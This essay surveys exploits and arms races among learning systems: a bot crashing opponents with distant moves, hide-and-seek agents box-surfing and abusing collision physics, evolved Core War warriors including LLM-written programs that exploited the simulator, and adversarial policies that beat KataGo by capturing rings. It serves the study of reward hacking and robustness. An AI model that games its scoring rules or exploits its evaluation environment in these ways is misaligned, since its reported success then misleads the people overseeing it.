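A rough calculation shows how easily a network could choose a move distant enough to exhaust a computer's memory. If a program stores one byte per square in a grid reaching from the starting point to the farthest move, a move 8,000 squares away along both axes requires 8,000 × 8,000 = 64 million bytes, about all the memory of a good personal computer in 1997. A network with an exponential output reaches that distance when the function's input is only 9, because *e*⁹ is about 8,100.

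Selection rewarded wins, and an opponent's forfeit counted as a win. The algorithm didn't need information about memory or why opponents had stopped playing. Networks that happened to open with distant moves won more often, so they had more descendants. The student had chosen the exponential function to give the bot a wide choice of moves, and nobody had intended it to crash other programs.

This is best classed as a rule exploit, because the move was legal on an infinite board and a bot that crashed forfeited the game. It wasn't an engine exploit, since the referee software worked correctly. It was also partly an opponent exploit, because the losing students could have protected their bots by storing only the occupied squares.

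The anecdote ends with the crashes, but a limit on how far a move may be from the existing pieces would have stopped this trick with little effect on the game. Cancelling any game in which a bot crashes would have been riskier, because a losing bot could then crash on purpose to avoid the loss.

### Hide-and-seek in a simulated room

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known example of an arms race between learning systems. It is also a good source of physics exploits, because both teams kept training long after the researchers had stopped expecting anything new. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed teams of up to three hiders and three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. Agents could also lock an object in place, and only their own team could unlock it.

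A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody scored. On each of the other 144 steps, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The researchers gave no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so using these objects could improve a team's score only by changing who could see whom.

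Both teams learned through self-play, and their strategies appeared in this order:

| Games played in training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase hiders, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
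| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The hiders needed only about 10 million games to counter the ramps, but the seekers needed about 270 million to counter the locked ramps, probably because their solution took more steps. A seeker had to bring a box to a ramp, climb up, get onto the box, grab it and move, and it gained nothing until it could see over the shelter wall.

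The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. They had not planned for the seekers' response, which they called box surfing. It worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they were not on the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore hold on to it and move the box along with itself.

Other surprises turned up while the researchers were developing the environment. Some hiders took a box and kept running away from the arena. Others exploited how the simulator handled contact between objects to push the ramps out of the arena. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

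The two ramp tricks were engine exploits, because they depended on errors in the software that simulated collisions. They were mild, since the agents could not reach the program's code or its record of the score, as some language models later could. Running away was a rule exploit, because the scoring rule required only that hiders stay out of sight.

Box surfing is harder to classify. It looks like a rule exploit, because the movement rule worked as written but nobody had meant it to let agents drag along the box they were standing on. But the experiment was meant to find out how many new strategies competition would produce, and Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of their six phases. An engineer training robots in the same simulator would have called it a fault, because a real robot can't move that way.

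To test whether the agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere, Baker and colleagues also retrained them on five new tasks that involved memory, locking objects and building. In three of the five, the agents learned faster and reached higher scores than agents that had started from scratch or first trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations. That is some evidence of transferable skill, but all five tasks used the same kind of simulated world.

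Later work put more emphasis on variety. In DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), each agent of the final generation had trained on about 700,000 different games in some 4,000 simulated worlds. The researchers kept some games out of training, including a version of hide-and-seek, and the agents could score in nearly all of them without further training. In the OpenAI experiment, the game stayed the same and only the opponents and the layout changed. The experiment shows that competition can produce a long series of new strategies from a simple score, but not how well those strategies would work in a different game.

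### Which repairs led to new exploits

The people who ran these contests had different ways to respond to an exploit, and they did not always use one:

| Exploit | Type | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a fleet behind an unhittable ship | Rule | New rules, including a ban on repairs | Eurisko designed a different fleet and won again |
| The unarmoured fleet of 1982 | Rule | The organisers asked Lenat not to return | He did not enter in 1983 |
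| Running out of the arena | Rule | Changed score, with a penalty for leaving | The hiders stayed and played |
| Box surfing | Rule | None from the researchers | The hiders learned to lock the boxes |

Only the new Traveller rules led to another winning exploit by the same entrant. Lenat writes that they opened up a different set of interactions between rules. This is easy to believe, because the organisers changed many things at once. For example, they made large guns much cheaper, which also affects the value of armour, speed and numbers. The result was effectively a new game that nobody had explored, and Eurisko already had heuristics for exploring it.

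The penalty in hide-and-seek was a much smaller change, which discouraged one unwanted behaviour and left the rest of the game as it was. Correcting the collision software would be a similarly narrow repair for the ramp tricks, since it would remove a move without changing either team's goal. But a narrow repair deals only with an exploit that someone has already seen, and box surfing took hundreds of millions of games to appear.

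The hiders made their own fix by locking the ramps. The seekers could no longer move the ramps, but these stayed at the edge of the arena, where the seekers later used them to climb onto the boxes.

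## Core War: what arms races between evolved programs produce

Hide-and-seek produced a long series of new strategies, but a strategy that beats the previous one may be no better against other opponents. Core War, a programming game that D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney published in 1984, allows a stricter test. People have written hundreds of programs for it, so researchers can evolve new programs by competition and then test them against opponents that had no part in their evolution.

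### How a warrior dies

Players of Core War call their bots warriors and write them in Redcode, an assembly language in which each instruction does one small job, such as copying a memory cell or adding two numbers. As in the 1961 game at Bell Laboratories, the warriors share one block of memory. It is typically a loop of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator puts the warriors at random positions, and they take turns running one instruction each.

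Nothing separates code from data, or one warrior's cells from another's, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own. Warriors usually attack by writing an instruction called DAT, which can't be run. A process (one running thread of a program) ends when it reaches a DAT, and a warrior dies when it has no processes left.

Each warrior starts with one process and can create more with an instruction called SPL. An opponent then has to stop all of them. The warrior still gets only one instruction per turn, so each added process slows the others.

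One of the earliest warriors, Dwarf, takes up only four cells:

| Cell | What the instruction does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds 4 to the number stored in cell 3 |
| 1 | Copies cell 3 to the cell that lies that many places beyond it |
| 2 | Jumps back to cell 0 |
| 3 | DAT, the bomb, which also stores the number (0 at the start) |

Dwarf drops its first bomb in cell 7, then bombs every fourth cell after that, taking three turns per bomb. The 2,000th bomb completes a circuit of the memory and lands on cell 3, which already holds a DAT. Dwarf never hits its own working instructions because the number of cells in memory, 8,000, is a multiple of four. Any opponent that stays in place and is at least four cells long is hit within 6,000 turns, but is harmed only if it runs the damaged cell.

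### Bombers, replicators and scanners

Dwarf is a bomber, a warrior that attacks at regular intervals without knowing where its opponent is. Replicators copy themselves all over the memory and run the copies in parallel. Scanners search for the opponent before they attack. Players call the three types stone, paper and scissors, because each tends to beat one of the others and lose to the third:

- Replicators tend to beat bombers, because they make new copies faster than blind bombing destroys them.
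- Scanners tend to beat replicators. A scanner often fills the cells it finds with SPL instructions, which make the opponent's processes spend their time creating more useless processes. Once the opponent has slowed to a crawl, the scanner finishes it off with DATs.
- Bombers tend to beat scanners, which are longer and more fragile. The bombs also act as decoys, because a scanner may mistake them for its opponent.

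The pattern is only approximate, and many of the best warriors combine two types. But it still means a player who always writes a warrior to beat the latest winner may end up back at the type they started with.

Programs in a shared memory can also evolve without a human player. In Tierra, a simulation Thomas Ray described in 1991, self-copying programs competed for processor time, and copying errors produced variants. Some of these were parasites, short programs that lacked copying instructions and ran their neighbours' instead.

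Researchers and hobbyists have evolved Core War programs since the early 1990s. A system called μGP produced some of the best programs for the "nano" version of the game, which has a very small memory. Kumar and colleagues report that most of these evolutionary methods did not scale to the full-size game. A random change to a Redcode program usually breaks it, so a search that relies on such changes mostly tests programs that do nothing useful.

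### How co-evolution fails

Even when a search can produce working programs, competition between them may not improve them. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020), a survey of evolved attackers and defenders, lists cycling and the forgetting of old opponents among the common failures, along with two others:

- Disengagement, in which opponents are so weak or so strong that nobody has any reason to adapt, or any way to.
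- Overspecialisation, in which a population learns to beat some of its opponents and neglects the rest.

Such failures are hard to study in a game like Core War, where nobody knows how good a program really is. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) therefore invented a game in which each player's quality is known. In the simplest version of their numbers game, each player is a number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. The evolutionary algorithm receives only the result of each game, but the researchers can also look at the numbers.

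*Co-evolutionary Design II*, a set of lecture notes by the computer scientist Jason Noble, describes a competition between two populations of 25. Each player's score came from matches against 15 members of the other population, and both populations climbed to the maximum. When each player met only one opponent instead, the populations periodically disengaged.

Suppose one population's numbers lie between 60 and 70 and the other's between 30 and 40. Every member of the first population beats every member of the second. All members of a population then have the same score, so selection doesn't favor a 69 over a 61 or a 39 over a 31. The numbers drift until the two ranges overlap again. One remedy is to reward players less for beating every opponent than for beating most of them. Noble compares this to teaching, where a test that every pupil fails doesn't help the teacher tell them apart.

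Watson and Pollack designed a game to produce overspecialisation. Each player had ten numbers, and the match went to whoever had the higher number in the position where the two players differed most. A player with one 9 and nine 1s beats a player with ten 4s, despite having a total of 18 against 40, because they differ by five on the first number and by only three on the others. The populations specialised in a few numbers at a time, and no good all-rounders evolved.

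Which failures are likely depends on the game. According to *Substitution of the Fittest*, cycling is more likely when strategies beat each other in a circle, overspecialisation when players have several objectives, and disengagement when the game favours one side. Core War strategies do beat each other in a circle, and its warriors have two objectives, to survive and to kill. The game favours neither side, so disengagement should be less of a concern.

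### Winning every match and getting worse

Another version of the numbers game produces cycles. Each player has two numbers, and the match depends on the one where the players are closest. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give an example with three players, which look like this when shifted to avoid negative numbers:

- (3, 1) beats (1, 0). They are closer on the second number, and 1 is more than 0.
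- (0, 2) beats (3, 1). They are again closer on the second number, and 2 is more than 1.
- (1, 0) beats (0, 2). They are closer on the first number, and 1 is more than 0.

If a trainer replaces the champion whenever a challenger beats it, the title can pass from player (1, 0) to (3, 1) to (0, 2) and back to (1, 0), and this cycle can repeat forever. Every new champion beats the last, yet after 300 changes the trainer has the same player as at the start. Watson and Pollack describe such a population as one that "chases its own tail".

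The same rule even allows a lineage of winners to decline:

| Champion | Numbers | Sum | How it beats the previous champion | Result against champion 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 10) | 20 | | |
| 2 | (11, 8) | 19 | 11 to 10 on the first number | Wins |
| 3 | (8, 9) | 17 | 9 to 8 on the second | Loses |
| 4 | (9, 7) | 16 | 9 to 8 on the first | Loses |
| 5 | (6, 8) | 14 | 8 to 7 on the second | Loses |
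| 6 | (7, 6) | 13 | 7 to 6 on the first | Loses |

Each champion gains one point on the number that decides the match but loses two or three on the other. By the sixth champion, both numbers are far below their starting values, and the original champion would beat every player in the table except its immediate successor.

How often this happens depends on which challengers appear. Funes and Pujals prove that with small random mutations and no upper limit on the numbers, the simplest trainer makes steady progress in the two-number game. Half of the winning challengers are better on both numbers, and the other half gain on one but lose more on the other, as in the table. On average, the first group raises the sum by more than twice as much as the second group lowers it. A decline as long as the one above would therefore be unlikely.

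An upper limit changes this, because a champion near the maximum leaves less room for challengers that are better on both numbers. Funes and Pujals show that the trainer then never settles on the best player. That may help explain why Watson and Pollack's ten-number version did worse. Noble reports that competition in that version could lower the players' true quality, and that random drift was not the only cause.

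### Measuring progress against ancestors

Scores from current matches can't show any of this, because each player's opponents change along with it. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish between progress against current opponents (local), past opponents (historical) and new opponents (global). They say that earlier competitive experiments had not shown long-term global progress. Most often, populations repeatedly abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies.

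In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to measure historical progress. After two populations have evolved together, the best player of each generation plays the best opponent from that generation and from every earlier one. A grid shows the result of each match as a shaded square. If a population has made steady progress, its later players beat old opponents by wider and wider margins, and the shading changes smoothly. If it has cycled, its players beat recent opponents but lose to some older ones, and diagonal bands appear.

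*Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) tested the method on a game for which the correct result was already known. The researchers evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Each player was a set of three probabilities, one for each move. When one population leaned towards paper, the other moved towards scissors, and the first then moved towards rock. This cycle took about 40 generations. The grid showed the expected bands after the researchers processed the image to bring them out.

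Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published grids. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular bands. The tartan pattern fits irregular cycling and random drift equally well, though some researchers had read it as evidence of cycling.

The method also follows only the best player of each generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, argue that this is not enough to detect failures such as disengagement, which concern the whole population. Instead, they have every member of every generation play every opponent. For an experiment of Cartlidge and Bullock's size, that takes about 26 million matches rather than 76,000, so Bader-Natal and Pollack suggest sampling generations or keeping only recent ones.

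### What remembering old champions can prevent

Old opponents can reveal a cycle, and training against them might also prevent one. If each new champion must beat the previous two, training can't cycle through the three players above, because (0, 2) beats (3, 1) but loses to (1, 0).

Champions can still cycle under this rule if the circle is larger. Suppose five strategies form a circle in which each beats the two behind it and loses to the two ahead. Each strategy in turn can then become champion by beating the last two champions, and the cycle can repeat forever. Requiring newcomers to beat the last *K* champions fails in the same way for a circle of 2*K* + 1 strategies.

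Remembering all past champions stops the cycle but doesn't produce a better player. In the circle of five, the fourth champion would have to beat the first three, but it loses to the first. The search ends there because no strategy in the game beats all the others.

Funes and Pujals reach a similar conclusion about games in which the ways of winning balance out perfectly. Their trainer drifts at random in such games, even with a larger population or a rule that each newcomer must beat the last *N* champions. Perfect balance is very unusual, however, and in most games that rule helps the search move in a consistent direction. Only experiments can show, therefore, whether remembering past champions helps in Core War.

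### The Digital Red Queen method

Kumar and colleagues, from MIT and the company Sakana AI, ran that experiment in January 2026. They named their method Digital Red Queen after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her as a metaphor for species that must keep adapting to avoid falling behind their competitors.

The method begins with one warrior, *w*₀, and adds another in each round. In round *t* it searches for the warrior that does best in battles with all its predecessors:

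*w*ₜ = the *w* that maximises the average of Fitness(*w*; {*w*₀, …, *w*ₜ₋₁})

The average is over random starting positions. All the warriors fight in the same memory at once, and the old ones never change.

Fitness rewards a warrior for staying alive and for outliving others. A battle between *N* warriors lasts at most *T* = 80,000 timesteps and distributes *N* points in total, with *N*/*T* points per timestep shared equally among the warriors still alive. As a formula:

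Fitness of warrior *i* = the sum over all timesteps of (*N* ÷ *T*) × (*Aᵢ* ÷ number of warriors alive)

*Aᵢ* is 1 while warrior *i* is alive and 0 afterwards. If two warriors both survive to the end, they get 1 point each. If one kills the other after 20,000 timesteps, they split half a point evenly for the first quarter of the battle and the winner gets the remaining 1.5, so the final score is 1.75 to 0.25. With more than two warriors, a warrior can also gain by surviving while the others destroy each other.

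Within each round, an algorithm called MAP-Elites looks for the new champion. It sorts warriors into a grid by two features of their behaviour, how many processes they create and how much of the memory they use, and keeps only the best warrior in each square. The search repeats four steps:

1. It picks a warrior from the grid at random.
2. It makes a changed copy.
3. It runs the copy in 20 battles from random starting positions and records its fitness and behaviour.
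4. It puts the copy in the matching square if the square is empty or the copy is fitter than the warrior already there.

A mediocre warrior can survive in the grid if it behaves unusually, and a later change may turn it into a strong one. With a single square in place of the grid, only the fittest warrior survived, and the search found worse champions, especially in later rounds.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, makes the changes in step 2. Its prompt contains the program, a short Redcode manual with examples, and a request to modify the program in ways that could improve its performance. The prompt doesn't include how earlier versions fared in battle. Larger models did not significantly improve results in preliminary tests. The model only writes and edits the code, and the warriors fight without it, although Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 440*, describes each warrior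 as calling the model.

The search also exposed gaps in the simulator. Kumar and colleagues mention in an appendix that they had to add a wrapper around the simulator's code to handle cases the language model's programs exploited, such as numbers that grew exponentially. Core War numbers should wrap around at the size of the memory, but Python integers have no upper limit. A program that starts with 10 and squares it repeatedly would have a number with about a billion digits after 30 squarings. This comes closest to an engine exploit, but Kumar and colleagues don't say in the appendix whether any warrior won a battle that way.

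### Specialists and generalists

Before running many rounds, the researchers tried a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. The language model had probably seen little Redcode in training, and a warrior it wrote without any search beat only 1.7% of the human ones on average. The researchers ran a 1,000-step search against each human warrior, which produced 294 specialists.

Together, the specialists beat 89.1% of the 294 human warriors and beat or tied 96.3%, or 283. The 96.3% figure includes every human warrior that at least one specialist could beat or tie. A single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average. This average is the better guide to what the search produced, because to match 96.3% of opponents in a tournament, an entrant would have to know each one in advance and send the right specialist.

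Kumar and colleagues then ran the method for many rounds, starting from each of 96 human-written warriors. They varied the history length *K*, the number of recent champions each new warrior had to face, and tested the resulting warriors in duels against 317 human-written ones. Average generality rose over the rounds. Their example of strong performance is a warrior that won 254 of its 317 duels, tied 14 and lost 49, for a generality of 84.5%.

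Generality counts ties, which probably gives only a small advantage here to warriors that are hard to kill but harmless. A tie requires equal average fitness over 20 battles, which is unlikely unless neither warrior ever kills the other. The strong example also won far more duels than it tied.

A longer memory also reduced cycling. The researchers found 77% fewer cycles of three champions with a history of ten champions than with a history of one. This fits the earlier theory well. The result doesn't show that cycles disappeared, and counting only cycles of three would miss some of the structure of larger ones.

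It is less clear that the memory made the warriors more general. Generality rose at every history length, including *K* = 1, where each newcomer faced only the latest champion. This may be because every search began with all previous champions in its grid, so even at *K* = 1 new warriors could be built from old ones, and later rounds built on more accumulated search. Without an equally long search against one unchanging opponent as a control, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing opponents and how much from extra searching.

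### Behaviour that converges and code that doesn't

Over the rounds, champions from the 96 runs became more similar in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues had not expected, while the champions' code stayed as varied as before. The researchers measured behaviour by each warrior's fitness scores against all the human warriors, and code by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. They compare the result to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

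A warrior's code still partly predicts its behaviour. A simple linear model given only the embeddings accounted for 46% of the variation in generality among warriors not used to train it. If such predictions improve, researchers could use them to discard weak warriors without running hundreds of duels.

The grids suggest that, on average, the fittest warriors created many processes and used little memory. Having many processes would help, because an opponent has to stop every one. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more memory did better. The researchers caution that these averages mix scores against different opponents.

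The similarity may come partly from the setup. All the runs used the same language model, manual, examples and fitness formula, which may have biased them towards certain solutions. The fitness formula, which rewards survival, is a more plausible influence than the model repeatedly writing the same program, because the code would then probably have converged too, and it didn't. Runs with a different model or formula could test this.

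### Whether this was an arms race

Kumar and colleagues use language models to evolve a single line of warriors. Each new champion has to counter the ones before it, so the test gets longer each round, but the old champions never adapt. In their summary for general readers, they call this an "adversarial evolutionary arms race", which is only partly right because only one side keeps changing. They acknowledge this in their paper and leave simultaneous co-evolution to future work.

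The test also changes less each round. The newest champion is one of two opponents in round 2, but one of ten in round 10. A warrior that did well in the previous round therefore needs fewer changes to do well in the next. The researchers found that behaviour changed more slowly over the rounds within each run, and they agree that this is partly to be expected because each newcomer has less influence than the last. An arms race between two adapting sides does not have to slow down in this way.

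The shrinking changes don't explain the convergence between runs so easily, but this convergence is weak. It doesn't appear in every run, only in statistics over many of them. The researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to the decline in variation. On that curve, if variation falls by a certain amount between rounds 1 and 10, it takes until round 100 to fall by the same amount again, and until round 1,000 to do so a third time. Full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds, so the runs can't show that all lineages are heading for a single best strategy.

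The gain in generality is the stronger result. In Simione and Nolfi's terms it is global progress, which most earlier experiments did not achieve, because the 317 human warriors played no part in selecting the champions (apart from any that also served as a starting opponent). However, the progress was against a fixed set of opponents, so we can infer little about what would happen if the human authors could study the new warriors and respond.

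### What came next in 2026

*DEI* (May 2026) extends the method to several different language models. Each runs its own search and, at the end of a round, sends its champion to the others as a possible opponent, without waiting for slower models. This is closer to an arms race than the original method because several lines of warriors develop at once and each changes the opponents the others face, although old champions still don't change. Core War has also become an arena for coding agents.

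Other researchers have applied the Red Queen idea to agents that improve themselves by editing their own code, testing the variants and keeping the better ones. Such agents often reach a point where the test no longer distinguishes between variants, which resembles disengagement in the numbers game. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves the agents and their evaluators together. According to the University of Cambridge's July announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), this lets the agents keep improving past that point and could reduce the computing power needed to develop them.

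When the evaluator changes, a rising score may reflect a better agent or an easier test, which is the problem Cliff and Miller tried to solve. Fixed outside opponents, such as the human-written warriors in Core War, can help distinguish the two. But nobody wrote those warriors to find weaknesses in the evolved ones, and self-play can leave weaknesses that only a deliberate attacker finds.

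## Adversarial players against superhuman Go programs

The best-documented weakness of this kind is in KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In 2022 researchers trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This adversary, which beginners can beat, won 97% of games against a version of KataGo stronger than the best professionals. KataGo's developer and others have since tried several ways to remove the weakness.

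### What self-play leaves out

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network proposes moves and estimates each player's chance of winning, and the search uses both to look ahead. Search depth is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the search examines before a move. KataGo trains by playing against itself and adjusting the network to imitate the moves chosen by the search and to predict the winner. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so imitating it improves the network, and a better network improves the search.

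This training improves KataGo's results in positions from its own games. It provides little practice in positions that neither side would normally create, but a different opponent may create them on purpose. Game theorists measure this risk by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² positions, but the gains of any opponent that beats a program give a lower bound.

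There was some reason to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. In idealised self-play, each player finds the best reply to the average of the other's past strategies. In a two-player game like Go, those averages approach a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Practical programs take shortcuts, so the proof doesn't cover them. Some researchers had also argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make cycles between very strong programs unlikely.

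### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. Its trainers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look at its internal weights. They changed ordinary self-play in three ways:

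- The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
- When its search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
- It started from random weights and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Its opponents became stronger, and later searched more deeply, as its win rate rose.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, an area containing a few stray enemy stones counts for neither side, even if those stones could never survive. Human players would normally agree to remove them. The win was therefore close to a rule exploit, although KataGo had trained under the same rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while it could still change the result, this adversary lost every game.

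They repeated the training against the patched program and got a very different adversary, which won by capturing a large group. It did not rely on an oddity in the rules, so its win was an opponent exploit. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table shows its results against the unpatched program, with the adversary using only 600 search visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
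|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer. Deeper search helps, but the last two rows cover 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it still had a winning move, and it chose a losing move every time.

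The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on a Go server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the three form a cycle. In a round robin among KataGo, the adversary and 20 professionals, KataGo would almost certainly finish first with one loss and the adversary last with one win, so the standings would give little sign of KataGo's weakness.

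### A ring that KataGo misjudges

In a typical game described by Wang and colleagues, the adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small square of stones that looked certain to die. KataGo's stones gradually surrounded the square and joined on the far side, forming a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside.

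Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the whole group. In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the discussion of the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so at each step a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the count arriving from one side and pass the total along. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the count can continue past its starting point and include the same liberties again. If a ring of 20 stones has three liberties, a count that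 keeps going reaches six after two laps and nine after three, so a group close to capture looks safe.

To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it has already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu was more than 70% confident that this, together with the rarity of large rings in training, was the main cause. In his tests, the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the stones inside stayed surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which completed or broke a ring. A few components in layer 26 reacted strongly to the difference. This helps locate the fault but doesn't confirm the counting theory.

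### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them. These rates are low, but a beginner would normally have no chance. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo.

People could copy the method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, the strongest bot available on the server at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat virtually anyone. Usually the human receives the handicap. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's strongest professionals, beat KataGo 2–1 with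 a two-stone handicap in his favour, apparently without using the ring.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), by the research institute FAR.AI, lists Fine Art among the other programs with the same weakness. Pelrine's wins are the more worrying kind of transfer because he needed neither the other bot's network nor practice games against it, so someone could develop an attack on an open-source program and use it against a closed one.

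### Three defences and what new attackers did to them

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a May 2023 version of KataGo that had this defense, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

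Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two other defences as well as later versions of this one. In the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. If the convolutional design had caused the problem, this program should have avoided it.

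The table gives the attackers' win rates. The new attacks come from adversaries trained against the finished defence. The defended program used 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | Earlier attacks | New attack | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 0% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% | 26% |
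| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | 78% | 467% |

All three new attacks captured rings. They differed in details such as the ring's size and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences mattered little to a human defender, who could capture the inner stones first. The defended networks handled the variants they had trained on but generalised poorly to new ones. There are very many variants because a fight around a ring also depends on the liberties of every group involved and on whether the inner stones can survive.

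The defences did make attacks harder. Against the nine-round defence, one separately trained adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. With equal search, the defended program lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it had started from.

Training on ring positions did not protect KataGo from another kind of attack. An adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo's moves would have made more sense if it could have captured a stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position prevented this. The rule so rarely changes the best move that the network had probably learned to ignore it. Deeper search overcame this attack more easily than it overcame the ring attacks.

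The transformer result weakens the first half of Wu's explanation, because the weakness evidently does not require a convolutional network. It supports the second half, that self-play contains too few rings. The high compute figure in the last row needs context, because the transformer had received only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 41,000 for the KataGo version in the first row. Most of the attacker's compute went into training the original adversary it was built on, and adapting that adversary took about 410 GPU-days.

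Tseng and colleagues found that each defended version of KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. One commenter on the LessWrong post had predicted that repeated attack and defence would instead go in circles: KataGo would learn to defend against rings in one corner, the attacker would move to another, and KataGo would forget the first defence. Training on the old games did not, however, protect KataGo against attacks it had not seen.

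### League training and exploiters

An earlier remedy trains many opponents at once. DeepMind used it for AlphaStar, a program that reached the Grandmaster rank in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar's training league had three kinds of players:

- Main agents trained against the whole league, including its past members, and met the opponents that beat them more often. DeepMind wanted these agents to become strong all-round players.
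- Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared across the league.

The league regularly added frozen copies of its players to the pool of opponents. Main exploiters then started again from a network trained on human games, so they had a chance to find a different weakness. An exploiter that played badly in general, like the Go adversary, could still be useful because the main agents had to learn to beat it.

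The nine-round Go defence was similar but narrower. It used one adversary, which continued training from its previous version each round and kept finding rings. A league of several attackers, with training sometimes restarted from scratch, might find more varied attacks. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest such methods for Go, but neither team tested them.

League training can leave the final agent with a serious weakness. Suppose a league for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper. The best strategy in that league is to play paper every time, which loses to any opponent that plays scissors. An exploiter would find scissors almost immediately, but finding the first ring attack on KataGo took about 2,200 GPU-days.

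An exploiter's failure to beat a program is also only weak evidence that the program is safe. Three of the nine adversaries trained by Tseng and colleagues did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat, which made those versions look more robust. The last adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions, so the earlier adversaries had evidently got stuck.

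### Work since the 2024 tests

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games in which the original adversary had formed rings against KataGo, this design cut the attack's measured chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, the test used an old attack, and the defences in the previous table also did well against old attacks.

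Attacks that take less computing to find could help defenders too. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations where a fixed agent fails, without training an adversary. It keeps a varied collection of these situations, as MAP-Elites did with Core War programs. MADRID could supply training positions quickly, but a Go program trained on them would still need to be tested against a newly trained attacker.

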